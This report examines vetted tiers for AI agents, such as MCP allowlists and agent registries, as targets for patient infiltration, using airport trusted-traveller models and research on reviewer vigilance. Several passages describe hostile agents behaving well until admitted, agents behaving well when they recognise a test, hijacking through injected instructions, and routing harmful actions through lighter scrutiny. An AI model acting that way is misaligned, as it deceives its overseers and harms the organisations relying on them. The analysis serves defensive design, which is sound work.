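# Vetted trust zones as targets for patient infiltration by AI agents

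## What vetted tiers are and why they might attract infiltrators

A vetted tier is a group of people, programs or AI agents that have passed a check and now receive more access or less scrutiny than others. Airports, intelligence agencies and software projects all use such tiers, and companies that use AI agents have begun to build their own. Vetted tiers save effort, but they may also concentrate value in one place and reduce scrutiny there, which would benefit an infiltrator who is willing to wait. An infiltrator here is a person, program or agent that enters the tier and acts against those who rely on it.

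### An approved registry of tools

Copilot, the AI coding assistant from the code-hosting company GitHub, can work as an AI agent, which is software that takes a job in plain language and carries it out through a series of actions, such as reading files, running code or calling other services. Many of those actions depend on outside tools, which the agent reaches through MCP servers, programs that offer tools or data using the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP is an open standard for connecting AI applications to other software. Administrators at a company that uses Copilot can create a registry of MCP servers and select a policy named "Registry only", which GitHub defines as "Only servers from the registry may run."

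According to GitHub's *Internal MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Insiders* (2025), developers can use such a registry to find and install approved servers, and it can also serve as an allowlist, which blocks any server not on it. Microsoft's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, registries, and allow lists* justifies the restriction on the grounds that MCP expands what an agent can reach, and that without limits an agent could connect to tools that expose sensitive systems or allow unsafe actions.

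How well the restriction works depends on how the software recognises an approved server. GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement* describes "Registry only" as a preview feature that matches servers by name or identifier alone, and recommends a stricter method, which became generally available in August 2026. GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) explains that this method can match a remote server by its web address and a local one by its exact launch command, and that it blocks any configuration it cannot verify. The method can also match by name, but GitHub calls this a convenience and "not a security control", because users can rename servers.

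The approved servers in this example form a vetted tier. The admission check is the test that decides who enters, here an administrator's decision to list a server. Scrutiny is the effort the company puts into checking each member or action after admission. Exposure is the most that one member could damage or take before someone stops it, so a server connected to the customer database has far more exposure than one that reports the weather. Dwell time is how long an infiltrator goes undiscovered, counted from either its entry or its first harmful act. The two figures can differ by years, so any statement about dwell time has to specify the starting point. Revocation means withdrawing a member's trusted status so that everyone stops relying on it.

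Companies can apply the same arrangement to skills, which are packaged instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads to do a particular task, such as filling in a PDF form. Another form is the enclave, a closed environment whose operators trust the members or programs inside. Some enclaves are sealed regions of a computer's hardware, and others are restricted teams or networks within an organisation. Hardware enclaves commonly rely on attestation, which is signed evidence of which software or hardware is running, but not that the software behaves well.

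### Agent registries and identity schemes in 2026

An agent registry is a directory that records AI agents' identities and sometimes vouches for them or scores them. Amazon Web Services (AWS) made one generally available on 31 August 2026. AWS (2026) describes it as a private, governed catalogue of an organisation's agents, tools, skills and MCP servers. According to its documentation, an approval workflow controls access, and both people and AI agents can search the catalogue. *What Is AWS Agent Registry?* (Winks, 2026), a page from the data-catalogue vendor Atlan, reports that Google, Microsoft and MuleSoft shipped similar registries within the same year.

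The public directories check much less. The official MCP Registry, which Model Context Protocol (2025) launched as an open catalogue, holds information that server makers report about themselves. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* says that the registry ties each server's name to a verified GitHub account or internet domain and leaves scanning code for security problems to others. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation", so a company cannot take a listing there as evidence that anyone has vetted the server.

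The Agent Name Service (ANS), which joined the Linux Foundation in November 2026, verifies only an agent's identity. Rudra (2026), in *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation*, explains that an operator proves it controls a domain name, receives certificates for its agent, and appears in a public log. Each version of the agent has its own name. A system that receives a request from the agent can then check that the registration exists, that nobody has revoked it, and that the agent holds the matching cryptographic key. The Linux Foundation's (2026) June announcement described a wider scope that included verifying an agent's permissions. But *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, on the Agent Name Service site, presents the specifications as drafts and notes that "Applications still decide what a peer may do."

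Other designs differ mainly in who keeps the directory. DNS-AID, which the Linux Foundation (2026) launched in May, lets agents find and verify one another through the internet's domain name system without a central registry. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people from China's domain registry body, proposes a hierarchy in which a root authority approves registries and the registries enrol agents. ERC-8004 is a public registry that both lists and scores agents.

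None of this is settled. In July, the United Nations' telecommunications agency announced a focus group on keeping agents identifiable and under human control (Constantin (2026), in *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy*). After a November meeting of the internet's main standards body, the identity specialist Heather Flanagan was still asking why anyone wants to identify agents (Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*).

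### What an admission check can establish

Admission checks draw on four kinds of evidence, and most real checks combine several of them.

An identity check establishes that the applicant controls a particular name, account or key. A stricter check makes this more certain but establishes nothing else about the applicant. Zhang and colleagues define three levels of authentication. The basic level verifies certificates, the enhanced level adds a search of public logs, and the advanced level confirms that the domain, its records and the certificate's key all belong together. An agent with a hostile owner could pass all three. Zhang and colleagues also list false claims about capabilities among the threats from malicious agents.

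An integrity check shows that an artefact, such as a program or a skill, has not changed since its publisher signed it. This protects against tampering on the way to the user, but not against a publisher who put something harmful in the program before signing it. The check also covers only one version. For a tool that runs on someone else's computer, an allowlist entry may specify only a web address, and the operator can change the program that runs there.

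Tests show how a candidate behaved under conditions the testers chose. They are the most direct evidence about conduct, but they cover only a small part of what an agent may meet in use, and a candidate that recognises a test has a reason to behave well in it. *AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025), a proposed design for an agent registry, attaches each piece of test evidence to a specific version of an agent, because agents change over time. Many registries require no test evidence. Winks points out that approval in the AWS registry does not cover an agent's accuracy.

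A candidate's record covers only the past behavior that someone observed and recorded. Registries often use rough substitutes for such a record, such as download counts. Pautsch and colleagues cite research on npm, the main registry of JavaScript software, in which different measures of popularity gave inconsistent results and popularity often hid that a package was unmaintained. Even a perfect record of a patient infiltrator will look the same as an honest member's while the infiltrator waits, because it behaves well on purpose.

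All four kinds of evidence concern the present or the past, so they cannot guarantee future conduct. A member's aims, owner, code or circumstances may change after admission, and some members conceal their aims from the start. The evidence can still make good conduct more likely, and a check that turns away most hostile applicants is worth having.

### The argument in three claims

The worry about patient infiltrators combines three claims that can be true or false separately: value is concentrated in the vetted tier, scrutiny is lower inside it, and an infiltrator therefore benefits from waiting.

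**Value concentrates in the tier.** An infiltrator would gain more from a place inside than from the same effort elsewhere, because members can reach more or because more people depend on each of them. Records showing that a few members hold a large share of both access and dependency would support this claim. Pautsch and colleagues cite a similar finding that a small number of maintainer accounts control most npm packages. But npm lets almost anyone publish, so the finding shows that reliance concentrates in software registries with or without vetting. To attribute the concentration to vetting, one would have to show that reliance on a member rose after admission. The claim would fail for a tier whose members could reach no more than strangers and had no more people depending on them. Whoever runs the admission check can also become a valuable target. The design by Zhang and colleagues allows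 for this, since the root authority can announce that a whole registry has become compromised or malicious.

**Scrutiny drops inside the tier.** This can happen by policy, when the rules prescribe lighter checks for members, or by habit, when reviewers relax around names they know. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* warns that malicious skills can direct an agent to leak data, and recommends installing skills only from trusted sources and thoroughly auditing those from less-trusted ones. This sensible advice assigns the audit to less-trusted sources, but it doesn't measure what users do. Better evidence would come from placing known faults in the work of vetted and unvetted contributors and comparing how often reviewers find them. Equal detection rates would count against the claim. So would a tier whose admission check is added to every existing control.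 GitHub's allowlist could work this way, since by itself it removes no later check, though developers might still look less closely at servers on the list.

**Waiting therefore pays.** The "therefore" needs more than the two claims before it. Let *V* be what an infiltrator could gain by attacking at once from outside, *W* what it could gain by attacking from inside, *q* the chance that it gains entry and remains undiscovered until it acts, and *C* the cost of behaving well in the meantime. Waiting pays when

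*q* × *W* − *C* > *V*.

Concentration raises *W* and lighter scrutiny raises *q*, but both can happen without making waiting the better choice. With invented figures of *V* = 10, *W* = 100, *q* = 0.3 and *C* = 5, waiting yields 25 and is the better choice. If the tier's operator caps exposure so that *W* falls to 40, waiting yields 7 and the infiltrator does better outside, although its chance of discovery has not changed. AI agents may differ most from human spies in what they give up by waiting (*C*). A person may have to give up years to a false role, while an agent that does its assigned work as it waits may give up very little. But a company that replaces its agents every few months leaves them little time to wait.

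The claim would be stronger if there were documented cases of infiltrators who behaved well for long periods and then took far more than quick attackers did. It would be weaker if evidence showed that most harm in vetted tiers comes soon after entry, or that operators usually discover patient infiltrators before they act. Either way, the record is biased because it leaves out undiscovered infiltrators and seldom covers those who gave up or failed early. A handful of spectacular cases can show that patience sometimes succeeds, but not how often.

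### The case for a vetted tier

The opposing position is that an organisation without a vetted tier still has agents working in its systems but knows less about them. The trade outlet Forkast cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 92 percent of security and information chiefs at large enterprises lacked full visibility into the identities of the AI agents on their networks. Registration gives each agent a name and an accountable owner, which makes an investigation possible after something goes wrong and may deter some infiltrators from applying.

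A tier also lets reviewers inspect more of what strangers do. Suppose agents take 1,000 actions a day and reviewers can inspect 100. Without a tier, they inspect 10 percent of everything. If 800 of the actions come from vetted members and reviewers inspect 5 percent of those, they have 60 inspections left for the other 200 actions, or 30 percent. The tier catches more harmful actions here as long as vetted members commit fewer than four times as many as strangers. Research on airport screening also finds that a vetted tier can raise overall security. The calculation assumes that a harmful action does equal damage wherever it comes from, and that infiltrators do not move towards the lighter checks. The worries about concentration and waiting are reasons to doubt the first and second assumptions, respectively.

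Finally, a tier allows its operators to revoke a member's vetted status, which isn't possible with an anonymous stranger who can return under another name. The value of revocation depends on how quickly and widely it takes effect. The maintainers of the MCP Registry can remove a malicious entry, but the Model Context Protocol project expects marketplaces that copy the registry's data to fetch updates only periodically, for example once an hour, and removing a listing does not delete copies that users have already installed. Pautsch and colleagues want every registry to show whether an agent is active, deprecated or revoked, with a time and a reason. They leave open who should have the authority to revoke.

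### Three kinds of infiltrator

An infiltrator may be hostile from the start, which is the case the argument about waiting describes. Because the hostile intention exists before admission, a better admission check might detect it, for instance by finding a false identity or a link to a known attacker.

A member that turned against the tier after admission was honest when it applied. Money, a grievance or pressure may change a person, and a new owner or an update may change a piece of software. Admitting the member was correct at the time, and a better admission check would not have helped. Only later scrutiny or periodic rechecks can reveal the change. Such a member may have spent years in the tier before doing any harm, and counting those years as deliberate waiting would exaggerate how often infiltrators plan ahead.

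An honest member that was taken over never changed its aims. Someone else gained control of its account or key or, if it is an AI agent, slipped instructions into the material it reads. The outsider immediately gains the standing that the member earned over a long time, so takeover is both a form of infiltration and an alternative to patiently earning trust. Identity checks can mislead because the name, key and record are all genuine. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for organisations that will soon deal with customers' agents, Loosemore (2026) writes, "A well-behaved agent stays within its permission anyway. A hijacked one won't." He therefore advises services to verify who sent an agent and what its user allowed, and then to limit the action with spending caps, a fresh confirmation from the user before anything irreversible, and a way to undo the result.

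## Airport trusted-traveller programmes: when lighter checks for the vetted help or harm

A trusted-traveller programme is a vetted tier for airline passengers. Applicants who pass a background check, which serves as the admission check, get lighter screening at the airport. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) runs one such programme, called PreCheck. Terrorists can also apply, and researchers have worked out how many would have to get in before a programme did more harm than good.

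### The RAND model

Jackson, Chan and LaTourrette (2011), in *Assessing the Security Benefits of a Trusted Traveler Program*, built a simple model of such a programme at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. They hold total screening effort constant, so whatever screeners take away from trusted travellers goes to the general public lines. The chance of detecting an attacker follows a formula from the mathematics of search:

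*P* = 1 − e^(−*r*)

Here *r* is the effort that screeners spend on one traveller. Detection rises steeply with the first units of effort and then flattens as it approaches 100 percent.

Suppose 100 attackers try to pass through security in a year and ordinary screening detects 80 percent of them (an *r* of about 1.61). Without a programme, 20 attackers get through. Now suppose travellers who make half of all trips apply, and the background check rejects 70 percent of attackers but also 20 percent of innocent people. The programme then covers 40 percent of trips. If screeners cut their effort on each of these by 75 percent, they free 30 percent of all screening effort. Shifting that effort to the other 60 percent of trips raises the effort on each by half. Detection rises from 80 to 91 percent in the general line but falls to 33 percent in the trusted line.

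If none of the 100 attackers apply to the programme, all of them face the stricter general line and about 8.9 get through. If 25 apply, the vetting check admits 7.5 of them, and about five of those get through the trusted line. About 8.3 of the other attackers get through the general line, for a total of 13.3. Although the programme admits several attackers and the trusted line misses most of them, fewer attackers get through than if the programme did not exist.

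If all 100 attackers apply, the check admits 30. About 20 of these get through the trusted line, and six more attackers get through the general line. The total of 26 is higher than it would be with no programme. At this level of screening, the programme makes no difference to the total when about 64 of the 100 attackers apply, which puts 19 in the trusted line.

Even when every attacker applies, a smaller cut in screening can make the programme slightly better than no programme. The best cut for trusted travellers is about 16 percent, with 19.6 attackers getting through. A cut of more than about a third would again be worse than no programme. In the table below, the figures for the best cut come from Jackson and colleagues, and the others follow from their formula.

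| Share of attackers who apply | Attackers through, 75% cut | Attackers through, best cut up to 75% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 25% | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| 50% | 17.6 | 16.7 |
| All | 26.3 | 19.6 |

*Assessing the Security Benefits of a Trusted Traveler Program* (2012), the version published in the *Journal of Transportation Security*, shares the working paper's overall conclusion that attempts to exploit a programme reduce its greatest possible benefit but do not always eliminate it.

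### When a programme helps

Jackson and colleagues ran the model for many combinations of public and attacker applications, and found four types of outcome.

When many travellers but few attackers apply to the programme, reducing checks on vetted travellers as far as the model allows works best. The programme can then halve the number of attackers who get through.

When a quarter of travellers and a quarter of attackers apply, cutting checks by 56 percent improves security the most. The gain is small, since 18.5 attackers still get through, but any cut up to 75 percent improves security, so planners have some room for error.

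If half of travellers and all attackers apply, planners no longer have that margin for error. Slightly reducing checks on vetted travellers helps, but reducing them too much does harm, and nobody running a real programme could know precisely enough what share of attackers apply to choose the right reduction.

When a small share of ordinary travellers but a large share of attackers apply to a trusted-traveller programme, any reduction in checks for vetted members makes security worse. If only a tenth of the public applies, this happens once half of the attackers apply.

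Under the formula, some reduction in screening will help if the tier contains a larger share of all travellers than of all attackers. In the case where every attacker applies, the tier holds 40 percent of travellers and 30 percent of attackers, so a small cut is worthwhile. But this condition doesn't determine how large the cut can safely be, and a 75 percent cut requires a tier with a much smaller share of the attackers.

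The quality of the background check matters most when many attackers apply. If all of them apply, 13.3 attackers get through a check that rejects 90 percent of attackers and 10 percent of innocent people, compared with 19.6 under the weaker check. When few attackers apply, Jackson and colleagues find that recruiting more of the public helps more than improving the check. Wrongly rejecting innocent applicants matters little because it only slightly reduces the effort that screeners can shift elsewhere.

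An airport that detects 60 percent of attackers has more to gain from extra screening in the general line than one that already detects 90 percent, so it can tolerate more infiltration. Even at 60 percent, if many attackers apply and checks on members are cut deeply, the background check may have to reject more than 95 percent of attackers for the programme to help. Jackson and colleagues found little research on how well background checks predict later conduct, and their rejection rates are assumptions.

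A small number of people take a large share of flights, which makes high participation easier to reach. RAND estimates that the 500,000 to 800,000 most frequent flyers account for a tenth of all trips. Covering half of all trips would take 10 to 17 million members. A more thorough background check would cost more and intrude further on privacy, which might discourage some travellers from joining.

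### The screening floor and re-checks

The model always gives trusted travellers at least a quarter of the normal screening, mainly because an honest member may carry a weapon for someone else. In 1986, Nezar Hindawi hid a bomb in his girlfriend's hand luggage without her knowledge. No background check on her would have revealed the plan, because she didn't know about it. Jackson and colleagues also considered travellers whom terrorists coerce, for example by threatening their families. In a vetted trust zone, both cases correspond to an honest member that an outsider has taken over, and only scrutiny after admission can protect against this.

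A floor on screening also limits exposure. If trusted travellers faced no screening at all, an attacker among them could choose a much larger weapon. Jackson and colleagues describe the figure of 25 percent as arbitrary, but their formula suggests that the floor gives up a modest gain if no attackers apply and avoids a much larger loss if all of them do. Abolishing all screening for trusted travellers would let 6.8 attackers through instead of 8.9 if none apply, 13.8 instead of 13.3 if a quarter apply, and 35 instead of 26 if all apply.

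Re-checks address a different problem, travellers who are honest when they join but later turn to terrorism. Jackson and colleagues suggest that attackers who hold trusted status for six months or more would be a concern if screening is much lighter for members. They propose one or two further checks a year, at unpredictable times. This could double or triple the cost of each membership. If one check costs $100, for instance, two or three would cost about $250 a year. At the time, other government programmes repeated their background checks no more often than every five years, and some never did.

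More frequent checks shorten dwell time, measured from when a member turns hostile, if turning leaves a trace the check can find. They help less against an infiltrator that was hostile from the start, because it has already passed the check once and will probably pass again unless the check improves or new information appears.

### Attackers who adapt

The model takes the number of attackers who come to the checkpoint as fixed. But an attacker facing a 91 percent chance of detection may choose another route onto the aircraft, attack the airport itself or pick a different target. Jackson and colleagues accept that this makes their results best-case estimates. A strict background check could also push attackers towards a weaker tier, such as the airport workers who reach secure areas with limited screening after a modest check.

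The share of attackers who apply is also an input to the model, although the model gives attackers a strong reason to apply. At the 75 percent cut, an attacker who goes straight to the general line gets through 9 percent of the time. One who applies first gets through 26 percent of the time, because acceptance raises the chance to 67 percent and rejected attackers return to the general line without penalty. If nothing outside the model discouraged them, nearly all attackers would probably apply, which is the case where the programme does worst.

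Jackson and colleagues point out that real attackers who apply face risks. An interview might expose them, the authorities might arrest them, and an investigation of their contacts might lead to the rest of their group. Publicised arrests could deter others. The good results in the left-hand part of the RAND tables, where few attackers apply, depend heavily on such deterrents.

### How often to check low-risk people

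RAND's trusted travellers all receive the same reduced screening. A related question is how to distribute a limited number of closer checks, such as bag searches, among people with different levels of risk. Press argued in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (2009) that someone with nine times the risk should receive three times as many checks, rather than nine times as many.

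Press assumes that exactly one person in a population is a malfeasor and that screeners know each person's probability *p* of being that person. They choose someone for each check at random, with probability *q*, and keep no memory of whom they have already checked. If a given person is the malfeasor, it takes 1/*q* checks on average to find him or her. Averaging over everyone gives an expected total of

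Σ *p*/*q*.

This total is smallest when each person's *q* is proportional to the square root of *p*.

For example, suppose a group has 80 vetted people and 20 strangers, and each stranger is nine times as likely as a vetted person to be the malfeasor. Finding the malfeasor by choosing people at random takes 100 checks on average. Choosing them in proportion to their risk also takes 100, because screeners keep stopping the same innocent strangers. The square-root rule, which chooses people in proportion to the square root of their risk, takes about 75. Each vetted person receives a third as many checks as a stranger, but the vetted group is four times as large, so it still receives more than half of all checks.

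Press extends the rule to checks that may fail. If a check detects a wrongdoer with probability *s*, the best *q* is proportional to the square root of *p*/*s*, so people whose guilt would be harder to detect need more checks. If a vetted infiltrator were nine times harder to detect than a hostile stranger, that would cancel out the ninefold difference in risk, and both groups should receive equal attention.

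Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013), in *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations*, describe Press's models as formulated "mathematically sloppily". They confirm the square-root rule under explicit assumptions, including that risk figures are accurate and that screeners don't remember whom they have already checked. If screeners can list everyone and choose the order, they should start with the person at highest risk and work down.

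In *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, Meng (2012) raised two more serious objections to Press's 2010 follow-up article. First, Press's formula for a fixed number of checks could produce probabilities greater than 1. Second, Press minimised the average time to find a terrorist who passes through airports repeatedly, but a terrorist carrying a bomb needs to get through only once. Meng argued that airports should instead minimise the chance of missing the attacker on that occasion. This means using all the available checks on the highest-risk people.

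In Meng's example, screeners can check 220 of 880 people. The attacker escapes 75 percent of the time if the screeners choose at random, about 34 percent of the time if they use a corrected square-root rule, and 15 percent of the time if they check the 220 riskiest people. For a single attack with reliable risk figures, Meng's criterion is clearly the right one.

An infiltrator, however, tries to make the risk scores unreliable. Suppose the attacker in Meng's example has got in among the 640 people with the lowest scores. Random selection still misses the attacker 75 percent of the time, but the square-root rule now misses 87.5 percent of the time, and checking only the riskiest people always misses. Meng recognises that terrorists may exploit any uneven system and does not offer the result as an argument for profiling.

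The better rule therefore depends on the harm the infiltrator intends. Press's approach suits an infiltrator that does small, detectable damage over a long period, because screeners get many chances to catch it, while Meng's suits one that strikes once. Neither helps much while an infiltrator is only waiting. Meng says that a checkpoint has no meaningful way to identify a terrorist who comes to the airport with nothing suspicious.

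### What happened with PreCheck

The best-known estimate of PreCheck's effect is a very small reduction in risk. Mark Stewart and John Mueller modelled the whole aviation security system in 2016, and their executive summary appears in Schneier on Security's *Security Analysis of TSA PreCheck*. They estimated that clearing half of passengers for PreCheck would reduce risk by an additional 0.021 percent for attacks by lone individuals and 0.056 percent for attacks by terrorist organisations. The benefits were slightly smaller with three-quarters cleared. The programme might reduce risk by up to 1 percent under realistic assumptions, but would increase it by about 0.1 percent under the worst assumptions.

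These figures are much smaller than RAND's because RAND counted attackers passing one checkpoint, while Stewart and Mueller included every layer of security that might deter or stop a bomb plot. They estimated that the layers together already reduced the risk by at least 98 percent, so a change at one checkpoint could not add much. Their later paper, *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks* (Stewart and Mueller 2018), gives a lower figure of 93 percent, but only for a terrorist organisation that has not been deterred.

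The 2016 study is also a model, so it cannot confirm that PreCheck worked as designed. In practice, TSA did not limit lighter screening to people who had applied and passed a background check. Fletcher (2015), in *Testimony of Ken Fletcher*, told Congress on behalf of TSA that the share of passengers receiving some form of expedited screening rose from 9.6 percent in September 2013 to 50 percent in November 2014. Part of that growth came from Managed Inclusion, which sent passengers who had not enrolled to the expedited lanes. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that TSA had not tested how effective the process was overall. Guthrie (2015), in *1 Million Reasons for PreCheck’s Success*, describes an inspector general's finding that faulty automated risk rules had sent a convicted felon and former member of a domestic terrorist group to a PreCheck lane, although he had never applied.

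TSA also probably did not move all the effort it saved to the general lines, a step that RAND's *Costs, Benefits, and Efficiency of Aviation Security Measures* (2012) had made a condition for better security. Fletcher reported savings of $319 million over two years from risk-based screening, and TSA's budget request for fiscal 2016 attributed a proposed cut of 1,748 staff to the same efficiencies. According to TSA figures that Cox presented to Congress for the screeners' union, the number of screeners fell from 47,147 to 42,525 between 2013 and 2016 while passenger numbers rose by 15 percent, a drop of about 22 percent in screeners per passenger. The Congressional Research Service's *Waiting in Queue* suggests that TSA may have been short of screeners partly because it overestimated how many people would join PreCheck.

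None of this shows how carefully screeners examined each ordinary passenger, and saving money is a legitimate aim. Mueller has argued for expanding PreCheck because it could lower costs at much the same level of risk. But under the RAND formula, a programme that keeps all the savings can at best match the security of having no programme, and any infiltration makes security worse. In the illustrative case, detection in the general line would stay at 80 percent. If no attackers applied, 20 of every 100 would get through, the same as without the programme. That would rise to 23.5 if a quarter applied and 34 if all did.

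### Which assumptions change for AI agents

An operator planning a vetted tier for AI agents could use the same model, replacing passengers' trips with agents' actions, but would need to change several of the model's assumptions.

A terrorist who applies to a trusted-traveller programme gives up personal details and risks arrest, but the owner of a hostile agent may risk little more than a refusal, especially if the registry does not know who the owner is. The operator should therefore expect most infiltrators to apply, and plan for the case in which the RAND results show the smallest benefits.

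**One actor can file many applications.** RAND assumes each attacker applies only once. If an admission check rejects 70 percent of hostile agents and judges each independently, an actor who submits ten has a 97 percent chance of getting at least one admitted. If the check rejects 90 percent, the chance is still 65 percent. These figures are upper estimates for near-identical agents, because a test that catches one will probably catch its copies.

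The larger difference comes after admission. In the RAND model, the 70 attackers whom the check rejects must still use the stricter line. But a single actor planning 100 hostile actions might need only one admitted agent to send them all through the lighter line. With a 75 percent cut in scrutiny, 67 of the 100 would then succeed, compared with 20 if there were no tier, and no cut in scrutiny, whatever its size, would do better than having no tier. The number of hostile agents that an admission check rejects is therefore a poor measure of security unless the operator also limits what each admitted agent, and each owner, can do.

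Some parts of vetting are easier with AI agents than with travellers. An airport has to persuade travellers to join, but a company can require all its agents to register, so a demanding check need not reduce participation. Re-checks may also be easier because the operator can repeat automated tests whenever an agent changes, without holding another interview.

**More effort may not mean more detection.** The RAND curve assumes that extra screening keeps finding more attackers, though at a diminishing rate. Jackson and colleagues note that extra officers who just stand around would add nothing. Running the same automated test on an agent ten times could also add nothing if the test has a blind spot. Detection among trusted agents could fall further than the planned cut in screening implies if reviewers also pay less attention to agents they trust.

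**A vetted tier frees reviewers' time, but the company may not spend that time on unvetted agents.** If it introduced the tier to cut the cost of review, it has an obvious reason not to. The company could check by comparing the review time spent on each action by an unvetted agent before and after the tier opened. If that time has not risen, the company is not getting the benefit that offsets infiltration in the RAND model.

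## Experiments on how closely people and AI agents check what they trust

In RAND's airport model, someone decides how much to reduce screening for vetted travellers. Scrutiny might also fall without anyone deciding to reduce it, because reviewers rarely find anything wrong among vetted members or because they come to rely on the check that admitted them. Psychologists have studied both effects in people for decades, and researchers have recently begun testing how readily AI agents accept what other agents send them.

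### Missing what is rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people doing that task missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did.

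Wolfe later found the effect in newly trained airport screeners, who looked for guns, knives and bombs in X-rays of five sets of bags. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, threats were rare in every set except the fourth. They detected threats better in that set, and the improvement continued in the fifth.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect in a working hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists, where about 1 percent of cases then contained cancer. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the inserted cancers. When six of them later read only those 100 cases, half of which contained cancer, in a single laboratory session, they missed 12 percent. The radiologists knew that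 the laboratory session was an experiment, but they would presumably take more care with apparently real patients, so lower motivation is an unlikely explanation for the higher miss rate in the hospital.

The drop occurs mainly because people become less willing to report targets. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from harmless items did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects, a common sign of publication bias.

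Some experiments suggest that people don't always miss more targets when targets are rare. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributes many laboratory misses to hasty responses that people can correct if the experiment lets them. This explanation fits rapid keyboard tasks better than radiologists' reports.

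### Why a vetted tier makes bad members rare

An effective admission check makes hostile agents rarer, which creates the conditions for the low-prevalence effect. Suppose 100 of 10,000 agents are hostile and the check rejects 90 of them but no honest agents. Hostile agents then fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,000. If, as in the mammogram figures, reviewers missed 12 percent of hostile agents before and miss 30 percent now, the number they miss still falls from 12 to 3. If their miss rate had stayed at 12 percent, they would miss about one. In this example, the low-prevalence effect reduces the benefit of the admission check but does not cancel it.

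A patient infiltrator is harder to catch because it rarely does anything harmful. If one agent in 1,000 is hostile and it misbehaves once in 1,000 actions, reviewers are looking for one action in a million. Few experiments have tested anything so rare. Some evidence comes from Airport Scanner, a game in which players search bags for 78 illegal items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92 percent of items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Players seemed to adjust to each item's frequency separately, so reviewers who often catch agents' ordinary mistakes could still miss deliberate sabotage.

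Being slower to raise an alarm when threats are rare can also be sensible. Evans and colleagues call this response "probably adaptive" in most circumstances. In the standard theory of such decisions, let *p* be the chance that an action is hostile, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. A reviewer who wants to minimise the total cost should raise an alarm when the evidence is more likely under hostility than under innocence by a factor of at least

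((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (*F* / *M*).

If hostile actions fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, this threshold rises about tenfold, so even a careful reviewer should flag fewer actions. But if members of the tier have ten times the exposure of strangers, *M* also rises tenfold and the threshold returns to its original level. Reviewers are mistaken if they account for how rare infiltrators are but not for how much damage each one could do.

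The experiment closest to a real vetted tier remains largely secret. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, studied how switching between PreCheck and standard lanes affects TSA officers' threat detection. The experiment separated the effect of officers' expectations from that of the actual threat rate. Ann Speed, who led it, could not reveal the results but said that airports would probably adopt some countermeasures. This suggests that the researchers found a problem, though not how large it was. *Determining the Optimal Time on X-Ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers* (Speed, Silva and colleagues, 2019) describes a further experiment in which about 200 officers examined X-rays for two hours under either PreCheck or standard procedures. Those results are not public either.

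### Relying on a system that is usually right

Automation complacency is a decline in how closely people monitor an automated system they trust. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review, the standard account, found it in experts as well as novices, mainly when other tasks competed for their attention. They linked it to automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence. *The digital scalpel*, an article on AI in surgery, describes both as results of the same process, which researchers have observed in aviation, nuclear power and process control. According to *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, people may then follow a wrong recommendation or fail to act because the system raised no alarm. Missing an infiltrator that no automated check has flagged would be an error of the second kind.

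*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 46 percent when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 80 to 20 percent.

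This sequence resembles that of a patient infiltrator, who behaves well first and does harm later. But every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how much of the deference came from that early record. The system was also simulated and made far more errors than a hospital would probably tolerate.

### Reviewing an agent's work

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people supervise a coding agent. The 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and passed the visible checks but had a hidden defect in two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they found and fixed the hidden defect in only 28 of 71 tasks, or 39 percent. In 79 percent of the tasks where they did not, they rated their confidence that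 the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Time spent was a better guide than confidence to whether participants resolved the hidden defect. They took 10.8 minutes on average when they resolved it and 5.8 minutes when they did not. Advanced programmers had a higher success rate (57 percent) than beginners (17 percent), though these groups had only seven and six people. Participants who regularly used AI agents did no better than the others.

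These results show that people can overlook a large share of an agent's defects while feeling sure of its work. Whether trust was the cause is unclear, because no group reviewed the same code believing it came from an untrusted source. The failures could reflect the difficulty of the tasks, since success rates ranged from 8 to 75 percent across them.

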